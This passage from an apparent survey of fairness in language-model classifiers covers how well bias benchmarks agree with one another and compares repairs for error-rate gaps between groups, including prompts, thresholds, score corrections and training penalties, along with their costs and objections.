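which is 0.45 here. The lower limit is −0.38. So a model's BOLD score for gender was at best a modest guide to its fairness as a classifier. The limit is approximate because at least seven of the models had no BOLD results. For race and religion, the correlations leave room for a much stronger link. Fine-tuning may also have changed how the models treated each group, so a prompted classifier could behave more like the model that generates the text.

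Generation benchmarks also agree poorly with one another. *Why Don't Prompt-Based Fairness Metrics Correlate?* (Zayed, Mordido and colleagues, 2024) compared BOLD with two similar benchmarks, HolisticBias and HONEST, on ten models. The average correlation was 0.3 for gender and 0.18 for religion. The benchmarks differ in their wording, the groups they cover and how they measure bias. Zayed and colleagues raised the correlations to 0.90 and 0.98 by paraphrasing the prompts and choosing the combinations that agreed best. Because they selected the prompts for agreement, the high correlations are weak evidence that the benchmarks measure the same bias.

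Results on a single benchmark also depend on the generation settings. When Cao and colleagues raised GPT-2's sampling temperature from 0.5 to 1.0 on five BOLD prompts, the share of outputs with negative sentiment rose from 4.6% to 15.6%.

Other studies have compared simple bias tests with more realistic tasks. *Bias in Language Models* (2024) tested seven models for gender bias about occupations. Picking the model that looked least biased on short, artificial tests was no better than picking at random for finding the one least biased at writing bedtime stories, user personas and language exercises. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026), which is closer to classification, found that the social status a model associates with a group doesn't reliably predict whether naming the group changes the model's decisions about otherwise identical cases.

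To test directly whether bias in generated text correlates with gaps in error rates between groups, a study would need to measure both on the same models. *FairLens* (2026) comes close. For eight models that interpret images, it reports how often a language model judges their written answers to be biased, along with gaps in their multiple-choice decisions about hiring, law and healthcare. But with eight models, a correlation between the two measures must exceed about 0.7 to be statistically significant, and the judge's errors could create or hide a correlation.

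## Ways to narrow the gaps

A platform that finds a gap in its classifier's error rates can reword the prompt, adjust the scores or retrain the model. Anyone can change a prompt, but adjusting scores requires an interface that returns them, and retraining requires the weights or a provider that offers fine-tuning. Methods that require more access to the model have mostly worked better. All of them can have drawbacks, usually lower overall accuracy or an increase in the other type of error, such as more false negatives when false positives fall.

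### Asking the model to be fair

The easiest fix is to add a sentence to the prompt. *Inducing Group Fairness in Prompt-Based Language Model Decisions* tested three such sentences on Civil Comments. The first was "Please be as fair as possible when making a decision." The second was about fairness towards comments about religion in general, and the third named a particular group, such as Jewish people.

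No wording of the instructions worked well. Some lowered the FPR ratio but made the classifier worse at separating toxic comments from harmless ones, while others improved the separation but left the ratio high. With these instructions, the FPRs for comments about Muslims and Jewish people were still about 40% higher than for comments about Christians, down from 89% for Muslims and 48% for Jewish people. Models newer than PaLM 2 S might respond better.

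Instructing a model to equalize false positive rates (FPRs) will probably work poorly with any model, because an FPR describes a whole set of comments and the model reads the instruction with one comment at a time. It has no record of how many harmless comments about Muslims or Christians it has already flagged, so it cannot compare the two rates. Atwood and colleagues add that a prompt cannot include an example of group fairness, because group fairness is not a property of a single comment. An instruction also gives a platform no direct control over how much the gap narrows, so a platform that wants to close half the gap can only try another wording.

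Instructions are better suited to faults that show up in a single case. For example, a model can ignore a stated race without knowing anything about the other applicants. Tamkin and colleagues found that a model's answers depended less on a person's group when the prompt included sentences such as a warning that discrimination is illegal.

### Choosing the examples in the prompt

A prompt can also include solved examples of the task. In *Selecting Shots for Demographic Fairness in Few-Shot Learning with Large Language Models*, Aguirre, Sasse and colleagues (2024) gave 12 older models ten examples at a time and measured the largest gap in true positive rates between groups. Adding random examples improved performance about 70% of the time but widened the gap about 60% of the time.

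The effect of adding examples to the prompt was hard to predict. On posts labelled for hate speech, random examples raised the F1 of two models, davinci-003 and Flan-UL2, by 6 to 8 points, but the gap between racial groups grew from 15 to 26 points for davinci-003 and shrank from 29 to 16 for Flan-UL2. Choosing examples similar to the case at hand gave the best compromise between performance and fairness on average, though no method was best on every dataset. Choosing examples from the same demographic group, which Aguirre and colleagues had expected to help, did worse than using a balanced mix.

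A more drastic option is to change the labels on the examples in the prompt, for instance by labeling low-earning women as high earners. Liu, Gautam and colleagues (2024) found in *Confronting LLMs with Traditional ML* that flipping labels significantly reduced bias, whereas ordinary examples and fine-tuning had only a moderate effect. Flipping labels also makes the classifications much less accurate, probably because the prompt then contains wrong answers.

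### Equal selection rates are a different target

Several studies of prompts aim for equal selection rates rather than equal error rates. Selection rates are easier to work with because they can be measured without true labels. But if base rates differ between groups, equalising selection rates forces errors. Suppose 10% of comments about group A and 30% of comments about group B are toxic. A filter that flags 20% of the comments about each group must flag at least 100 harmless comments per thousand about A and miss at least 100 toxic comments per thousand about B.

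*Improving LLM Group Fairness on Tabular Data via In-Context Learning* (Cherepanova, Lee and colleagues) tests methods for equalising selection rates between men and women on income, credit and health insurance data. In one method, a language model writes a fairness instruction and revises it over 100 rounds based on the resulting selection rates. Another gives the model examples of similar people of the same gender and raises the share of positive labels among the examples for women. A third, which requires access to the model's weights, tunes 50 artificial tokens at the start of the prompt.

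These methods improved the ratio of the lower selection rate to the higher one, as they were designed to, in 31 of 32 combinations of model, dataset and method. But the corresponding ratio for error rates got worse in ten of the 32, which an auditor who checked only selection rates would have missed. For instance, with Mistral 7B on ACSIncome, well-chosen examples raised the selection-rate ratio from 0.86 to 0.99 and left accuracy at 76%, but lowered the error-rate ratio from 0.89 to 0.59.

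The improvements in selection rates are probably slightly overstated too, because Cherepanova and colleagues measured them on the same cases they used to choose the best prompts.

In another method, larger models reviewed their own answers in batches of 40 and changed some of them if the selection rates differed between groups by more than 15 points. On the Adult data, this raised Claude Sonnet's selection ratio from 0.50 to 0.98 but lowered its accuracy from 79% to 73%. The error-rate ratio got worse in five of the eight tests.

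### Showing the model many cases at once

If instructions fall short because the model is given only one case at a time, one remedy is to give it more. Chhikara, Vedula and colleagues (2024), in *Few-Shot Fairness*, put 12 people in each prompt along with a definition of fairness, such as equalized odds. They repeated each prompt with the people in five different orders and took a majority vote. A revised version of the paper tests newer models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini.

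Adding a definition of group fairness to the prompt improved the fairness score and lowered accuracy in all 72 comparisons. The score is the share of batches in which the two groups' selection rates are within 20 percentage points of each other. It is calculated this way even when the prompt asks for equal error rates, for which it is a poor substitute. If a model selected the three qualified men in a batch and the three unqualified women, the selection rates would be equal but the error rates would be as far apart as possible.

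Random guessing also does well on this score. Without solved examples, the definitions raised the score from about 0.51 to 0.59 on average, while accuracy fell from 68% to about 58%. Tossing a coin for each person would score about 0.61, with an accuracy of 50%. So the models' answers may have become fairer on this measure partly because they became more random.

Each batch also contained three people for every combination of group and true label, which a real user couldn't arrange without already knowing the labels. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that prompt-based repairs looked 36% to 138% fairer on test sets with this kind of artificial balance than on sets with realistic proportions.

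Chhikara and colleagues had far better results, with scores close to 1, when they told models to give the same treatment to two people who differed only in gender. But both people were in the same prompt, so the model only had to give the same answer twice, and real loan applications don't come in matched pairs.

### A threshold for each group

A platform that has scores can set the error rates directly. Suppose it raises the threshold for comments about B until their FPR falls from 15% to 5%, the same as for A, and that this raises their FNR from 20% to 45%. The filter now flags 70 fewer harmless comments about B but misses 75 more toxic ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on how bad each error is. The errors also affect different people, since flagging a harmless comment affects the person who wrote it, while missing a toxic one affects the members of B it attacks.

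This equalises only the FPRs. To satisfy equalized odds, Hardt and colleagues proposed combining group-specific thresholds with randomisation. Using the old threshold for a random half of the comments about B and the new one for the other half would give an FPR of 10% and an FNR of 32.5%, between the rates for the two thresholds. Randomisation can also worsen a group's error rates, which equalized odds often requires for the group that the classifier handles better.

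For example, the platform could match B's new rates by applying the filter to a random two-thirds of the comments about A. From the remaining third, it would remove a random selection equal to 1.7% of all comments about A and leave up the rest. The FPR for A would stay at 5% and the FNR would rise to 45%. Alternatively, the platform could leave the filtering of comments about B unchanged and raise the FPR for A to 15%.

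| | FPR, A and B | FNR, A and B | Harmless comments removed | Toxic comments missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original filter | 5%, 15% | 20%, 20% | 150 | 80 |
| Higher threshold for B | 5%, 5% | 20%, 45% | 80 | 155 |
| Higher threshold for B, randomised verdicts for A | 5%, 5% | 45%, 45% | 80 | 180 |
| Worse FPR for A | 15%, 15% | 20%, 20% | 240 | 80 |

Hardt and colleagues' method selects the shared pair of error rates with the lowest total loss. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the third row, with 260 errors, is better than the fourth, with 320, but the original filter made only 230. The extra 25 missed comments about A benefit nobody, and two identical comments about A could now be treated differently. The higher threshold also makes the PPVs diverge, to 64% for A and 83% for B, as expected from the conflict between the criteria.

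Randomising verdicts has the practical advantage of working without scores. If a model returns only labels, an auditor could still equalise its error rates this way, although only by making some of those rates worse.

### A correction added to the score

Group thresholds require the platform to know the group in every new case. FRAPPÉ, a method that Alexandru Țifrea and colleagues published in 2024, avoids this by training a small second model that reads the comment and outputs a correction to the filter's log-odds:

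corrected log-odds = filter's log-odds + correction.

A score of 0.6 has log-odds of 0.41. If the correction is −0.8, the new log-odds are −0.39 and the score falls to 0.40, so at a threshold of 0.5 the platform leaves the comment up. The second model learns its corrections by minimising

(distance from the original scores) + λ × (difference between groups in the scores of harmless comments).

The first term keeps the corrected scores close to the originals, so the filter can still recognise toxicity. Raising λ gives more weight to closing the gap, an adjustment that instructions don't allow. The correction needs true labels and group membership during training, but only the text afterwards.

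Atwood and colleagues found that this narrowed the FPR gaps of the prompted classifier without a severe loss in AUC, which no instruction did. The second model did almost as well with 128 numbers per comment from an old, small text model as it did with PaLM 2's activations, so the method could work with any provider that returns log probabilities. But it requires many labels, since the dataset has about 405,000 training comments.

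A correction of this kind could also address the cause of a gap. If a filter scores quoted insults too high, the second model might learn to lower the scores of quotations, whichever group they are about.

In *CAFP*, Arévalo and Oliva (2026) average a classifier's predictions over versions of a case that differ in the protected attribute. They report that this cuts the average gap in error rates by up to 45% and keeps accuracy within half a percentage point of the original. Averaging removes the direct influence of the group named. But a filter that ignores the group and misclassifies quotations gives every version the same score, so averaging would leave its false positive rates at 5% and 15%.

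### Asking the model for the group as well

Xian and colleagues also wanted a repair that works when nobody knows the group of a new case. Their solution is to have the language model estimate it. For equalized odds on the income task, the method works as follows:

1. Ask the model whether the person earns more than $50,000, and read the label probabilities.
2. Ask which race the person is likely to be, once supposing that the income is above $50,000 and once supposing that it isn't.
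3. Multiply the answers to get a probability for each combination of race and income.
4. Use people whose race and income are known to recalibrate these probabilities with a logistic regression.
5. Train a small fair classifier on the recalibrated probabilities.

When the text makes the group obvious, as most biographies do, two questions are enough, one for the label and one for the group. The language model stays unchanged.

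The group probabilities matter because the most accurate classifier under a fairness constraint depends on them, often in a simple way. To equalise FPRs in the toxicity example, the rule would be to mark a comment if

P(toxic) − P(harmless) > w(A) × P(about A and harmless) + w(B) × P(about B and harmless),

with the two weights chosen to make the rates equal. Suppose w(A) is −0.31 and w(B) is 0.40. A comment that is certainly about B then needs a toxicity probability above 0.58, and one that is certainly about A needs only 0.41. If the group is a toss-up, the threshold is 0.51. The rule therefore acts like group-specific thresholds that soften when the group is uncertain, and it involves no randomisation.

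Xian and colleagues tested the method on five datasets with GPT-4o and three open-weight models. They measured how much accuracy each classifier kept as they tightened the fairness requirement. The method generally gave better trade-offs between accuracy and fairness than both the unrepaired model and the same fair algorithms trained on the open models' activations.

The method's advantage depended on the amount of labelled data. On the Adult dataset, with Llama 3.1, it was the best option with fewer than 1,000 examples. It gives the fair classifier only four numbers per person, which limits overfitting but also meant it soon stopped improving as data was added. With somewhat more data, training on 97 features derived from the census data did better, and with the most data (up to 20,000 examples), training on the model's activations did best.

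Dropping the questions about the group made the results worse in nearly all cases, with exceptions on COMPAS, BiasBios and Civil Comments. On COMPAS, this was probably because the model was bad at guessing race, with a balanced accuracy of 66%, where chance is 50%. On BiasBios, the occupation probabilities already revealed the person's gender 88% of the time, so asking about gender added little.

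### A test at a college

Many organisations buy a classifier and can adjust only its outputs. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) simulated this with 168,550 student records from a college in Ontario. A conventional model predicted which students would finish their programmes, so that advisors could contact the others. A false positive meant that no advisor contacted a struggling student, and a false negative meant that a successful student took up a scarce appointment.

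The researchers tried six repairs from the fairness literature, which moved errors between groups without consistently reducing the disparities. Two of the repairs, as implemented, treated the smaller group as the disadvantaged one, so they directed corrections to groups that were already doing well. Small, marginalised groups remained poorly served. McConvey and colleagues call the result "fairness theatre", in which the summary measures converge while the errors that students experience persist or get worse. Publishing the counts of true and false positives and negatives for each group, before and after a repair, would reveal this.

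### A penalty during training

With access to the weights, developers can put the gap into the training objective. MinDiff, which Google researchers introduced in 2019, adds a penalty to the usual loss:

L = prediction loss + λ × D(scores of harmless comments about A, scores of harmless comments about B).

D measures how different the two sets of scores are. The usual choice is the maximum mean discrepancy, whose square is

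D² = average k(a, a′) + average k(b, b′) − 2 × average k(a, b).

Here a and a′ are scores from A's set, b and b′ are scores from B's, and k is close to 1 for two similar scores and close to 0 for two distant ones. For example, if each set contains the score of one harmless comment, 0.3 for A and 0.5 for B, and k = exp(−(difference)²/0.02), then D² is 1.73. If training lowers the second score to 0.4, D² falls to 0.79, so bringing the scores together reduces the loss.

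The penalty compares whole distributions of scores, so it doesn't depend on a particular threshold. Comparing the scores of toxic comments instead would target the false negative rate, and averaging both penalties would target equalized odds.

MinDiff requires training the classifier, so Atwood and colleagues could not apply it to a prompted one and instead used it on the version that takes PaLM 2's activations as input. There it generally kept more AUC than the FRAPPÉ-style correction for the same reduction in the gap. Both methods used the same training data, so the comparison is reasonably fair, though it covers only one model and one dataset.

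The most striking result in Aguirre and colleagues' study came from applying a different fairness penalty to a small fine-tuned model, included as a baseline. On the hate speech data, the penalty cut the gap in true positive rates between racial groups from 60 points to 13, and F1 rose slightly, from 72.7 to 73.2. The other two datasets started with much smaller gaps, and the penalty narrowed them less, from 16 points to 11 and from 9 to 8, with F1 falling by 2 points in the last case.

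### Results and costs compared

| Repair | Access to the model | Labelled examples | Group of each new case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness instruction | Prompt | Only for testing | Not needed |
| Solved examples | Prompt | A few, or a pool to choose from | Needed by some methods |
| Group thresholds | Scores, or verdicts with randomisation | From every group | Needed |
| Averaging over groups | Scores | Only for testing | Needed if the input doesn't state it |
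| Added correction | Scores | From every group | Not needed |
| Label and group questions | Scores for two or more questions | From every group | The model estimates it |
| Training penalty | Weights or activations | From every group | Not needed |

Collecting labels is therefore the main cost of any repair that reliably targets error rates, and an organisation that has enough labels may not need a language model. Li and colleagues compared eight repairs for conventional models with eight prompt-based repairs for language models, mainly GPT-4o mini, on income, reoffending and credit data. The conventional repairs did 48% to 60% better on three fairness measures, two of which compare error rates, and gave 11% higher accuracy. They still did better when the prompt-based repairs were tested on stronger language models.

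Fine-tuning the language model on all the training data worked much better than prompting, but did not make it significantly fairer than the conventional methods. These results come from old public tables of numbers and categories, where conventional models have always been strong. The language model is much harder to replace for classifying comments and biographies.

### Objections to using group membership

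Group-specific thresholds treat two people with the same score differently because of their group. In Corbett-Davies and Goel's bail example, equalizing false positive rates meant holding white defendants to a stricter standard. Many people find such treatment unfair in itself, and it can be illegal. In the US, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 bars employers from using different cutoff scores on employment tests because of race, sex, religion or national origin.

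One valid argument for separate thresholds is that they can make up for scores that are miscalibrated by group, but this justifies correcting the scores, not equalising the FPRs. In the earlier calibration example, a score of 0.6 understated the toxicity of comments about B. Correcting for this would make the filter stricter on those comments, which could widen an FPR gap.

Another reply is that FRAPPÉ and MinDiff use groups only in training, so the finished classifier never receives anyone's group. That may matter legally, but the difference in substance can be small, because a text often reveals the group and a classifier can learn to treat comments that seem to be about B more leniently. Xian and colleagues' rule does so explicitly, with thresholds of 0.41 and 0.58 in the example above. Whether this is objectionable seems to depend on what the classifier has learned. It is hard to object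 if the classifier has learned to stop misreading quotations, but if it has learned to lower a comment's score for mentioning B, that amounts to a group threshold.

Inferring the group also raises a privacy concern. For a toxicity filter, the group is whoever the comment mentions, so there is little privacy to protect. A lender using the same method would have a model guess each applicant's race, which the applicant may not have wanted to disclose, and the guess could be wrong. People usually defend the practice by pointing out that nobody can measure a gap without some information about groups, and that leaving race out doesn't remove its influence because other facts are correlated with it. These points support collecting group data for an audit more strongly than they support guessing every applicant's race. An organisation can also avoid the issue if a model without personal attributes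 works as well. McConvey and colleagues cite a study of Wisconsin public schools in which predictions based on students' communities matched predictions based on individual data, without explicit use of race or gender.

Any repair also depends on a list of groups. Cherepanova and colleagues warn that optimising for one attribute, such as gender, could introduce or amplify biases on unmeasured attributes. Multicalibration handles overlapping groups, but it corrects scores and doesn't equalise error rates.

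### When the model or the data change

A repair is fitted to its training data, so the gap can return when the data changes. Suppose half of the harmless comments about B are quotations, and after the repair the filter marks 9% of those and 1% of the rest, for an FPR of 5%. If a news story raises the share of quotations to 80%, the FPR rises to 7.4% and the gap returns, even though the filter and the threshold are the same.

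The repaired filter's measured FPRs could also match by chance. If both are exactly 5%, on 900 harmless comments from one group and 700 from the other, the 95% interval for the gap is still about 2 points either way. The gap should be measured on comments that weren't used to choose the repair, because a threshold chosen to equalise the rates in one sample will usually equalise them less well in the next.

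There is some evidence that a correction can still work when applied to a different model. Atwood and colleagues trained a FRAPPÉ-style correction on PaLM 2 S and applied it unchanged to the larger PaLM 2 L. It still narrowed the gap, but it reduced AUC more than it had on the original model. They suggest that one correction might eventually work for many models. This was a mild test of that idea because both models are from the same family, and trying the correction on another company's model would be a better test.

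Thresholds are probably more fragile. If B's threshold is 0.70 and an update adds 0.5 to the log-odds of every comment, the filter will mark comments that used to score as low as 0.59.

An update can also remove access to the outputs a repair needs. Xian and colleagues' method and the added correction were both designed to use log probabilities, which the newest commercial models mostly don't provide. Xian and colleagues mention two substitutes, sampling many answers and asking the model to state a probability, but they didn't test either. Both would probably give the fair classifier coarser scores.
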